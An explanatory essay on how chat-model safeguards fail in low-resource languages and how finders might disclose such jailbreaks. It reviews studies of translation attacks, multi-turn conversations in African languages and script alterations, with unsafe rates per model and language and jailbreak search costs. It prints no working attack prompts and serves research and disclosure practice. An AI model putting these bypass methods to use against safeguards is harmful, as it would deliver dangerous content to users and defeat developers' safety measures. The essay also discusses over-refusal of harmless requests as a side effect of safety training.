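# Responsible disclosure of language-specific jailbreaks in deployed chat models

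## Jailbreaks, low-resource languages and vulnerability disclosure

A chat model is a large language model that a company has trained to hold conversations and offers to the public. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks depend on the language used, as when a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request in isiZulu or Bengali. Information about such a weakness could help the developer fix the model, but it could also help other people misuse it. Responsible disclosure is the set of practices for handling this information. It developed in software security, where people have argued for decades about whom to tell about a flaw and how soon to tell the public.

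### How developers keep a chat model from harmful answers

Developers train chat models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of dangerous material. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model replies. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chat model to produce replies that this second model scores highly. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, supplies further training examples.

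Refusal is a learned tendency rather than a list of forbidden requests in the code, so the surest way to learn how a model treats a request in Hausa is to try it in Hausa. If a developer strengthens this tendency too much, the model also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Developers therefore put other safeguards around the model. Classifiers, or guard models, are separate programs that check the user's input, the model's draft answer or both, and block what they score as harmful. After release, staff and automated tools watch accounts for patterns of misuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of one does limited harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual comparison,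 to slices of Swiss cheese in a row, each covering holes in the others. This works only if the holes fall in different places. If a developer built the refusal training, the classifiers and the monitoring mainly from English material, a request in isiXhosa could pass through all three.

Users often reach a model through a product made by a different company (the deployer) from the one that trained it (the developer). A bank, for example, may build a customer-service assistant on a developer's model and add its own filters. The same weakness can therefore show in one product and stay hidden in another.

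A jailbreak can happen without an attacker. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an intentional scenario, in which a malicious user exploits the language, from an unintentional one, in which someone writes in their own language and the safeguards fail. In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT handled a question about self-harm safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer it unsafely in Thai and Swahili, though a person asking it in Swahili is probably not attacking the model.

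Deng and colleagues sorted replies into safe, unsafe and invalid, where invalid replies were irrelevant or incoherent. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. The language gap is the unsafe rate in one language, or group of languages, minus the rate in the comparison group, for the same model and requests. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, and a weakness in one language may or may not be that broad.

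### Why safeguards can be weaker outside English

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of how safety training fails, provides much of the explanation with its notion of mismatched generalization. A model gains its abilities from pre-training on vast and varied text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs, so it can carry out some requests that it has never learned to refuse. Deng and colleagues explain the language problem similarly, arguing that the model acquires its languages in pre-training but developers do not properly regulate that ability in safety fine-tuning, which has concentrated on English.

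A 2025 survey cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, had also found that English dominates. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that safety research on other languages lags behind research on English, and that the gap is growing.

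Classifiers are also skewed towards English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one, the developers of a guard model trained for Southeast Asian languages reported a 48% better defence success rate than Llama Guard, Meta's English-centred guard model. Another team built a classifier for Singapore's mix of English and local languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services, and the team found that naively translated training data made it worse. Both teams were evaluating their own tools, but the results agree.

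An experiment in *The Language Barrier* (2024) suggests that missing safety data is only part of the problem, and that translating the English data would not be enough to fix it. The researchers translated a standard set of human preference data into different languages and trained a model on it, by supervised fine-tuning and by RLHF. Training in high-resource languages lowered the rate of harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. A likely reason, which Lemofouet and colleagues also give, is that the model saw too little of these languages in pre-training to learn much from safety examples in them.

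*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares how the model represents prompts internally. Within a language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a prompt had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations tied to safety in English. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers do not claim that the weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

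Some harms have no English counterpart to transfer from. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. Translating an English test set into Hausa would have been very unlikely to reveal this.

Models are also less able to answer in low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* reports that their replies are less relevant in these languages, so some of what looks like caution may be incomprehension. The jailbreak weakness is most serious in languages that a model handles well enough to be useful but in which it has had too little safety training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translation alone often got past GPT-4's safeguards. Developers have improved their safeguards since then. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found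 that simply translating a request now mostly fails on the commercial models they tested, but longer conversations still often succeed.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use in pre-training. A language was high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Marx and Dunaiski used the same 0.1% cut-off for four African languages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili) each had a share of 0.0095%, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%.

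The number of speakers does not enter into it. Bengali, with 285 million native speakers by Deng and colleagues' figure, counts as low-resource.

The cut-off is a convenience, and other studies use different ones. It is based on one archive, which its maintainers say "has always been biased towards English content" (Common Crawl, 2024), and a developer may well have trained on other text too. Models can also behave differently in languages with the same share of the archive. In Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, most models gave harmful answers in Afrikaans nearly as often as in English, but the results for Kiswahili, which has the same share as Afrikaans, did not closely match those for Afrikaans. The low-resource label gives a finder a reason to test a language but cannot replace the test.

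### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

People who find faults in software have long had to choose between full disclosure, which means publishing all the details without waiting for a fix, and secrecy, which means keeping them from the public in the hope that attackers will not learn of the fault. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports between finders and software vendors since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, its charter made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities in computer systems.

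Full disclosure took place largely through mailing lists. According to eWeek's *When to Shed Light*, lists such as BugTraq began as a way for system administrators to learn of problems early, but as security drew more attention, less disciplined newcomers joined and reports appeared before patches existed. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerability notes on its website, while reserving advisories for especially serious cases. The first question in its FAQ was whether it was now going "full disclosure". A year later Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". Bruce Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that Culp wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves and stop arming hackers.

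The best-known reply is also from Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argued that secrecy wrongly assumes that attackers will not find the fault themselves and that vendors will pay to repair faults nobody has heard of. In his view, a fault harms users far more than the vendor, so the vendor treats it mainly as a public-relations problem, which publicity makes urgent. He recalled that when researchers wrote to vendors privately, the vendors ignored them, and some threatened legal action. When researchers announced a fault but withheld the details, vendors called it theoretical. Once researchers published everything, vendors repaired the faults. This is an advocate's recollection and he gives no figures, though CERT/CC also reports that it often meets vendors with no way to receive or handle outside reports.

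Coordinated disclosure, which many people still call responsible disclosure, came out of this standoff. The finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Schneier approved, but said the arrangement works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. He granted that full disclosure also alerts attackers who did not already know of the fault. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* puts more emphasis on the number of people involved. It defines coordinated disclosure as gathering information from finders, coordinating who receives it, and disclosing the vulnerability and its mitigations to those affected, including the public.

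The practice has since entered law. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that United States civilian agencies must adopt disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up coordinated disclosure. But the practice has never been fully settled. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2011) described an "uneasy truce" between researchers and vendors that was breaking down. He relayed one explanation, that researchers had turned to phones and embedded systems, whose makers did not know the history. CERT/CC compares the reactions of novice vendors to the stages of grief.

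Companies usually receive reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme or a bug bounty. In a disclosure programme, the company publishes a contact point and a policy on what it wants reported and how it will respond, but it need not offer payment. Many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. In a bug bounty, the company pays for reports that qualify, so it must specify which products and kinds of fault count. A jailbreak can easily fall outside that list. Cattell and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's 2023 bounty as one for flaws in infrastructure. They prefer the word "flaw" for AI systems because it includes behaviour that violates a system's stated purpose or policy without being a security bug.

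### Four decisions for a finder

AI developers came late to vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* takes coordinated disclosure as its model and acknowledges that best practice is not yet clear. It describes a process for developers to inform each other, so an outside finder has to work out most of the rest. CERT/CC reduces disclosure to two questions that a finder keeps asking until nothing remains to be done: what to do with the information, and who else should have it. For a jailbreak in one language, these questions lead to four decisions.

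Deciding whom to notify is simple when a single vendor is responsible for the flaw. CERT/CC once handled a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and could not determine whom to notify, because the method's inventors had not deployed the affected systems and nobody had a list of those who had. A language-specific jailbreak falls between these cases. It is found in a particular developer's model, but if it results from training practices common across the industry, it may also work on other developers' models and the products built on them.

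The finder also has to decide how much to publish. A report can state only that a model's safeguards are weaker in a particular language, or it can add the rates of unsafe responses by type of request, or it can include the full inputs. Naming the language may already reveal most of the method, whereas naming the affected product reveals little about how to exploit most software faults.

People who find software flaws often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and keep the finding under embargo (out of public view) until it passes. CERT/CC observes that companies running their software as an online service can often repair it quickly for most customers. The big chat models run this way, but the model itself is harder to repair. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises people in *Securing AI* to expect slower and imperfect fixes for machine-learning systems. A sensible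 definition of a fix is therefore a change that lowers the unsafe rate for the reported weakness, confirmed by a new test.

CSET also recommends that disclosures inform users and security managers, not only vendors, because users must protect themselves while a repair is partial. The people most exposed to a weakness in Bengali are those who use the model in Bengali, most of whom never try to bypass a safeguard, and the organisations that deploy it for them. A security notice in English, on a site that administrators read, may reach very few of them.

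## How much weaker safeguards are outside English

A finder who reports that a chat model is unsafe in Bengali needs to show that the language is the cause. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 30% of test requests in Bengali and 28% of the same requests in English. The language gap, here the Bengali rate minus the English rate, is only 2 percentage points, so the model's safeguards are weak in general and a fix aimed at Bengali would miss most of the problem. If the English rate were 3%, the gap would be 27 points, and the weakness would lie mainly in how the model handles Bengali.

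A negative gap means the model is safer in the tested language. Some papers give a ratio instead, which can mislead because "three times as often" could mean 3% versus 1% or 90% versus 30%.

To measure the gap, researchers translate a fixed set of harmful English requests and send both versions to the same model, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence. They then count the harmful replies in each language. Most of the difficulty is in translating the requests and judging the replies. A poor translation can make a harmful request meaningless, and the person or model judging the replies may not read the language well. The choice of requests also affects the result. If someone has already reworked them in English until they succeeded, the rate of harmful replies in English will be high and the measured gap will be small or negative.

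### The 2023 measurements

The best-known figure on this subject is 79%, from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Three researchers at Brown University used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them using hand-written guidelines. An answer counted as harmful if it encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step toward it, which is a fairly low bar.

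In English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0.96% of the instructions. The rate was 53.08% in isiZulu, 43.08% in Scottish Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani. The combined rate for the four languages was higher, at 79.04%, because it counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in any of them. This rate is relevant to an attacker who keeps switching languages until one works.

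A pooled rate counts an instruction as successful if it gets through in any of the languages, so it can't be lower than the highest single rate. It will usually be a good deal higher, because safeguards fail on different instructions in different languages. If these failures had been independent, the chance of an instruction getting through in none of the four languages would have been 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84, or about 0.16, for a pooled rate of 84%. The actual rate was 79%, so the weaknesses overlapped somewhat.

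The 79% rate combines attempts in four low-resource languages, while the 1% rate for English comes from a single attempt. In the same paper, the researchers also pooled four high-resource languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) and got 10.96%, which is a fairer comparison. The gap between the two pools is 68 points. The gap with English is 52 points for isiZulu alone and 34 points for the plain average of the four low-resource languages. The pooled rate is relevant to an attacker who can try all four languages with a translation tool. The isiZulu rate is relevant to someone who just writes to the model in isiZulu, so it is the rate to quote in a report about isiZulu.

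In the same year, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a test set of a little over 300 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese; the medium-resource ones are Arabic, Korean and Thai; and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' summary of the results, harmful content was about three times as likely in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones.

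Deng and colleagues measured unintentional exposure and deliberate attack separately. In the unintentional tests the model received only the translated request, while in the deliberate ones it also received a malicious instruction. The distinction affects the measured gap between English and other languages, because a strong attack may work in English as well. The Brown researchers also tried a widely shared English jailbreak text on GPT-4, and it succeeded 55.77% of the time, slightly more often than translation into isiZulu. If they had combined that text with translation, the success rate could have exceeded the English rate by at most about 44 points.

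These two papers group languages differently. Bengali is low-resource in MultiJail but mid-resource in the Brown study, where GPT-4 answered 13.27% of the Bengali instructions harmfully. A figure for "low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages it covers.

### Single requests to newer models

The most direct update is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations and training data. The researchers reran MultiJail on 13 models, which they describe as released in 2025–2026, and collected 81,900 answers. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a gap of 2.3 points. They conclude that the gap "has largely closed for frontier models", which they had expected because training data has become more multilingual.

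The results for individual models vary much more than that average suggests:

| Model | Low-resource minus high-resource unsafe rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
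| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Three models, Mistral Large 3, EXAONE and Llama 3.1, account for almost all of the average gap. The other ten average about −0.2 points. Two of the three are small, with roughly 8 billion parameters, but size cannot be the whole explanation because Gemma-2-9B is about as small and has hardly any gap. A gap near zero does not make a model safe. Across the 13 models, more than a fifth of the harmful requests in high-resource languages got harmful answers.

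In this rerun, the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic have gaps within 1 point, but Lee and colleagues list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8. Their statement that all the frontier models from the three companies are within 1 point therefore needs correcting.

The reported p-value for the overall difference of 2.3 points is 0.24, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if there were no real gap. If every language supplied an equal share of the answers, the comparison between the low- and high-resource groups used roughly 57,000 answers. If those answers were independent, the difference would be more than six standard errors from zero, and p would be far below 0.001. A p-value near 0.24 would fit a sample of about 2,000 answers.

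Perhaps the researchers averaged over the models first, which would be reasonable because 13 models' answers to the same request are not 13 independent pieces of evidence. But they do not state the unit they used, and their significance marks for single models are just as puzzling: the −1.5 gap for Qwen 3 is marked significant, while the +17.4 gap for Llama 3.1 is not. The p-value is therefore poor evidence that there is no gap. The individual gaps are more informative and support the narrower conclusion that plain translation into Bengali, Swahili or Javanese now makes little difference to the leading commercial models in this test.

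### How the wording of the requests changes the gap

The rerun is in an appendix to a larger experiment on English and Korean. That experiment shows how easily a test can reverse the direction of the gap. Lee and colleagues assembled 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. Professional translators put them into Korean. For 670 of the tasks, they also replaced American places and institutions with comparable Korean ones, so that language and setting could vary separately. The team tested 14 models and scored the answers from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous details.

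On these tasks, the models were safer in Korean than in English. The average score was about 10 points lower in Korean, and 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean on the tasks without a national setting. This contradicts most earlier work. To explain it, the researchers point to the original requests, which used role-play and other elaborate devices. Red-teamers had refined these requests in English against models from American companies, and some of what made them effective probably did not survive translation.

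To check, the team reduced every task to one or two direct sentences and asked again, this time counting only whether the model complied. The average difference between the languages fell to 0.9 points, but its direction depended on the type of model. In Korean, the five closed commercial models complied less often, by 4.5 points on average, and the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. If the team had used only the elaborate requests, it would have missed a real weakness in the open models.

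Over-refusal also explains part of the apparent safety in Korean. The models refused more of the harmless counterparts in Korean too, in some cases about twice as many. It doesn't explain all of it, because when the models gave a substantive answer to a harmful request, 12 of the 14 gave less harmful content in Korean. But a low unsafe rate looks less impressive if the model also refuses ordinary users' harmless requests, and a finder can check for that only by including such requests in the test.

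Moving a scenario from the United States to Korea had a smaller effect, lowering the score by about 4 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered a request about obtaining an untraceable gun when the request named Dallas but refused when it named Incheon. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the opposite result on another Korean benchmark, CAGE, where culturally adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE covers broader kinds of harm and uses prompts written by a language model, so both results could be right. Neither result justifies assuming that a translated American request represents what a Korean user would ask.

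Automated scoring is a further source of error. The team used panels of three models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. The panel that did best on English answers scored 0.882 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed harms and false alarms (1 is perfect). On answers to the fully Korean version, it scored 0.754. The team therefore chose a panel that was slightly worse in English but more consistent across versions. A finder who uses a single judge model and checks it only in English would not notice such a drop.

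### Longer conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski, at Stellenbosch University, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They began with single requests from MultiJail. To guard against bad translations, they translated each request and back again with Google Translate, then kept the 47 requests whose back-translations were much closer than average to the originals on three measures of similarity.

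Most of these requests did not produce harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model with a harmful-answer rate above 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few requests, this is weak evidence that the safeguards work equally well across languages. DeepSeek-V3's 17.4% represents about eight harmful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

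Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49% harmful rate that Deng and colleagues found for Kiswahili on an older ChatGPT model. They do not say whether it comes from the unintentional tests or the deliberate ones. If it comes from the deliberate tests, they are comparing plain requests with attacks, and the improvement since 2023 is smaller than it appears.

For longer conversations they used a collection of 537 exchanges in which human testers had spread a harmful aim over several messages, and 55 passed the translation check. They sent the translated messages automatically, one after another, to all seven models. In a separate experiment native speakers corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves with three of the models, adapting to the replies. Harmful answers were common in both:

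| Language | Machine translation (%) | Gap to English (points) | Human testers (%) | Gap to English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | – | 88.1 | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | −3.4 | 89.4 | +1.3 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | −10.4 | 63.3 | −24.7 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | −23.6 | 61.7 | −26.3 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | −27.0 | 58.0 | −30.0 |

Nearly all the gaps are negative, which was likely because every conversation in the collection had already worked in English. A new set, written in isiXhosa by people trying to jailbreak the models in that language, might give a very different result. The table is good evidence that these models were weak in long conversations, but it provides much less evidence about whether they were weaker in English than in isiXhosa.

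Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower isiZulu and isiXhosa rates to bad translation rather than better safeguards. They note that success rose with translation quality (with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92), that these two languages produced more irrelevant and garbled replies, and that native speakers raised the rates by over 12 points. The garbled replies support their view, but the other evidence is weaker. Translation quality fell in almost the same order as the amount of text available for training, so the models' command of each language could explain the pattern equally well. Human testers also raised the English rate by 15.3 points, with no translation involved, so the gaps between English and these two languages grew slightly. Much of the gain may have come from having a person who could adapt to the model's replies.

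Success rates also depended heavily on the tester. Each language had three testers, except Kiswahili, which had one. In isiZulu, the testers' success rates ranged from 29.17% to 78.79%, so a finder relying on only one of them could have reported either a minor problem or a severe one. The percentages for each model in each language are based on 9 to 26 conversations.

The paper's abstract and conclusion also give different headline figures. The average rate rises from 59.8% with machine translation to 75.8% with human testers in the abstract, but from 59.5% to 77.08% in the conclusion. The reported gains for isiXhosa and isiZulu are 12.3 and 12.7 points in the abstract but 28.6% and 30.6% in the conclusion. The rates by language agree with the abstract's gains and are safer to cite. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were several generations old when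 the paper appeared in May 2026, so these results don't show whether their successors hold up better in long isiXhosa conversations.

### Small open models

The strongest recent evidence for a large gap comes from *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark presented in July 2026. It covers 385 AdvBench instructions in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers from high-resource (English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French) to low-resource (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese). Besides plain translation, it uses three other ways of altering a request, such as mixing languages or changing the script. *Minionese* tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, three small models that anyone can download.

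For translated requests to Llama, the average success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to nearly 80% in the lowest. In the lowest tier it was about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Swahili, in the third tier, had much higher rates than its tier would predict, at 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, which is another sign that the amount of available text is only a rough guide to risk. The other alterations ranked the languages differently, so a model that refuses translated requests in a language may still comply when the same request is altered in another way.

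Ifebi and colleagues report the sharpest drop in refusals between the second and third tiers. Llama's refusal rate fell from 75% to 31%, Qwen's from 88% to 50% and Aya's from 75% to 31%. Each of these tiers has 16 combinations of language and alteration, and the percentages match counts out of 16, so they appear to describe combinations rather than individual requests. If so, Llama's drop represents seven combinations. The drop is real, but how abrupt it looks also depends on where the researchers drew the line between tiers.

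They also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a request). In the third tier, these classifiers could usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models evidently had some information about the harm, but they often answered the harmful requests anyway. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance in the later layers. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they have not shown that strengthening the harm signal in the activations would restore refusals.

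The success rates are probably too high. The researchers counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, whether or not it contained anything harmful. They screened out incoherent replies, but checked only the detected language, the validity of the characters and the length, so a long reply that repeats the same Guarani phrase would pass. The reported coherence rate was close to 100% everywhere, which is surprising for models of this size. All the translations came from Google Translate, and the researchers warn that back-translating the answers for scoring may have biased the results for the lowest tier.

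*Minionese* and the MultiJail rerun conflict less than they seem to. Both tested Llama 3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in the rerun. Its gap was 17 points in the rerun and roughly 70 in *Minionese*, but the two studies used different requests, languages and scoring rules. The rerun found little or no gap for the large commercial models, which *Minionese* did not test. However, the rerun covered only three low-resource languages, and only Javanese is in the lowest tier of *Minionese*. Good results for GPT-5.2 in Bengali therefore don't establish how it behaves in Yoruba or Guarani.

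Safeguards in a small open model are likely to be much weaker outside English, but a finder who claims a large gap in a leading commercial model will have to demonstrate it. A company that builds its product on a small open model may have a much more serious problem with non-English jailbreaks than the leading developers do.

### Garbled answers and the need for a native speaker

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 instructions in Hmong. The model answered 150 harmfully and refused 24. The researchers labelled the other 346 answers unclear, a problem that can arise when a finder cannot read the language.

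A finder who does not know Hmong and uses only two labels, harmful and safe, would label 346 of these 520 answers safe because they are unclear and contain no usable harmful advice. The reported unsafe rate would then be 29%, well below the 53% for isiZulu, and the developer might reasonably decide to deal with Hmong later. But GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong instructions, and 86% of the 174 answers that were clearly harmful or clearly safe were harmful, compared with 76% in isiZulu. If the finder instead counted every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, as *Minionese* does, the rate for the same 520 answers would be 95%.

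In English, GPT-4 gave five harmful answers and no unclear ones, so it normally understands and refuses these instructions, and something about Hmong or the translation changed that. The rate of harmful answers was 28 percentage points higher in Hmong. The English results don't explain the 346 unclear answers in Hmong, and the Brown researchers did not analyse their causes in depth. In low-resource languages generally, they saw GPT-4 repeat phrases until the text made no sense, misread an instruction, explain a sensitive word without acting on the request, or only identify the language and translate the request into English.

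A Hmong speaker can sort out much of this. If Google Translate garbled a request, the answer doesn't test the safeguards, and the finder should correct the wording and ask again. If the request was sound, the speaker can read the answer in Hmong instead of relying on a back-translation, which may make a usable answer look like nonsense or a useless one look coherent. If the answer really is nonsense, the model's poor Hmong, rather than its safeguards, is providing some protection. That protection may disappear when a later version of the model handles Hmong better, so the report should list these cases separately from the safe ones.

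Leaving out the English baseline can also lead a developer to the wrong fix. The 58% that Marx and Dunaiski measured in isiXhosa conversations would look alarming by itself, and a developer could respond by adding isiXhosa safety data. Compared with the 88% for English, it suggests a weakness in long conversations that isiXhosa data alone would be unlikely to fix.

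## When a weakness in one language counts as a vulnerability

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the weakness is not yet public, that the developer can fix it within a limited time, that keeping it secret until then reduces harm, and that publishing it afterwards helps users. These assumptions all hold for many software bugs, but any of them may be false when a chat model is less safe in Hausa than in English.

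### Testing the four premises on languages

An embargo is useful only if attackers do not already know what it covers. The general weakness has been public since 2023, when the Brown researchers published their GPT-4 results, and anyone who has heard of it can try other languages with a translation tool. The specific combination of model, language and type of request may still be new. If it is, the protection an embargo gives depends on how hard that combination would be for someone else to find.

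Finding a jailbreak sometimes takes very little money. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, built tools to combine more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200. These figures are for jailbreaks in general, not language attacks, but it still makes sense for a finder to estimate how much effort repeating a search would take. Other people have probably already noticed a weakness that can be found in an afternoon with a translation tool, while one that appears only when a fluent isiXhosa speaker steers a long conversation is more likely to be new.

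It may also be unrealistic to expect a fix. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns from examples roughly which requests to refuse and which to answer, and that no model gets this right for every new input.

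But the premise requires only that the developer can deal with the reported weakness, not with every possible one. In June 2026, under heavy pressure from the US government, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier that, by its own account, blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A language weakness may well take longer to fix, because the developer needs data and reviewers in that language. If no fix is likely, a deadline can still limit the embargo, but the embargo then gives the developer time to add monitoring or alert deployers, which may take days rather than months.

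The premise about silence is the weakest of the four when the flaw is specific to one language. Most software bugs hurt people only if someone exploits them, so keeping quiet at least limits the number of people who can. But a Swahili speaker who asks a chat model about self-harm gets the same bad answer whether or not the finder publishes, and silence leaves both that person and the organisation offering the model unaware of the risk. Silence may not hold back attackers much either, because, as FAR.AI points out, someone refused by one model can take the request to another.

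The best reply is that some models have capabilities that others lack, so an attacker who needs those capabilities can't switch to another model. A finder can also tell deployers that a model is unreliable in Swahili while keeping the working inputs private. This is only a partial answer, since the name of the language may be most of what an attacker needs. Still, withholding the inputs is much easier to defend than concealing that the problem exists.

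Finally, publication may do little for users. People who run software on their own machines need to hear about a bug so they can install the patch. A developer that hosts a chat model updates it for everyone at once, so users have nothing to install, and few Hausa speakers will read the paper anyway.

Cattell and colleagues describe a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased and that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. They argue that members of that group and other users need to know so that they can adapt, that the vendor deserves a chance to fix the problem, and that the auditor should widen its tests. A language that the developer left out of its safety tests is in much the same position as the unexamined group. Cattell and colleagues also note that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and that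 nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. If nobody publishes the weakness, outsiders may have no record that the model was ever unsafe in Hausa, for example, and no reason to check the next version.

A finder who rejects one premise can keep the others. If the weakness is already well known, a private report still helps the developer, but waiting to publish achieves little. If the weakness is new and no fix is expected soon, there is more reason to warn users early and just as much reason to keep the inputs private.

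### Vulnerabilities, flaws, benchmark results and jailbreaks

How well the premises hold depends on what the finder has found. Security people use "vulnerability" in a fairly strict sense. Cattell and colleagues take their definition from CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which defines one as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. This definition fits badly when a chat model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, because the model has not leaked any data and is still running normally.

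The term "vulnerability" fits better when the model has access to other systems. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses in English to reveal another customer's balance but reveals it in isiZulu. The bank's security team would readily recognise this breach of confidentiality as a vulnerability. Kumari reports similar advice from Microsoft in *Explained*, an article on AI jailbreaks for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

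Cattell and colleagues introduced the term "flaw" for problems that the strict definition leaves out, namely unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's intent and scope. Intent is the model's stated purpose and intended uses, while scope is the boundaries of its intended operation, including which inputs and outputs count as valid.

Taken literally, this definition gives a developer two ways to dismiss a language report. It can argue that one more weak language is hardly unexpected after the 2023 results. If its documentation lists twenty supported languages and Hausa is not among them, it can also argue that Hausa inputs were never in scope. Neither argument is very convincing. A policy against helping people build weapons does not normally make exceptions for unsupported languages, and a developer that expected the behaviour had more reason to prevent it. Cattell and colleagues anticipate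 the scope problem and propose a way to extend a model's scope to common uses that its makers did not foresee, with an independent panel to settle disputes. It is simpler to drop the word "unexpected" and treat any behaviour that breaks the developer's stated purpose or policy as a flaw.

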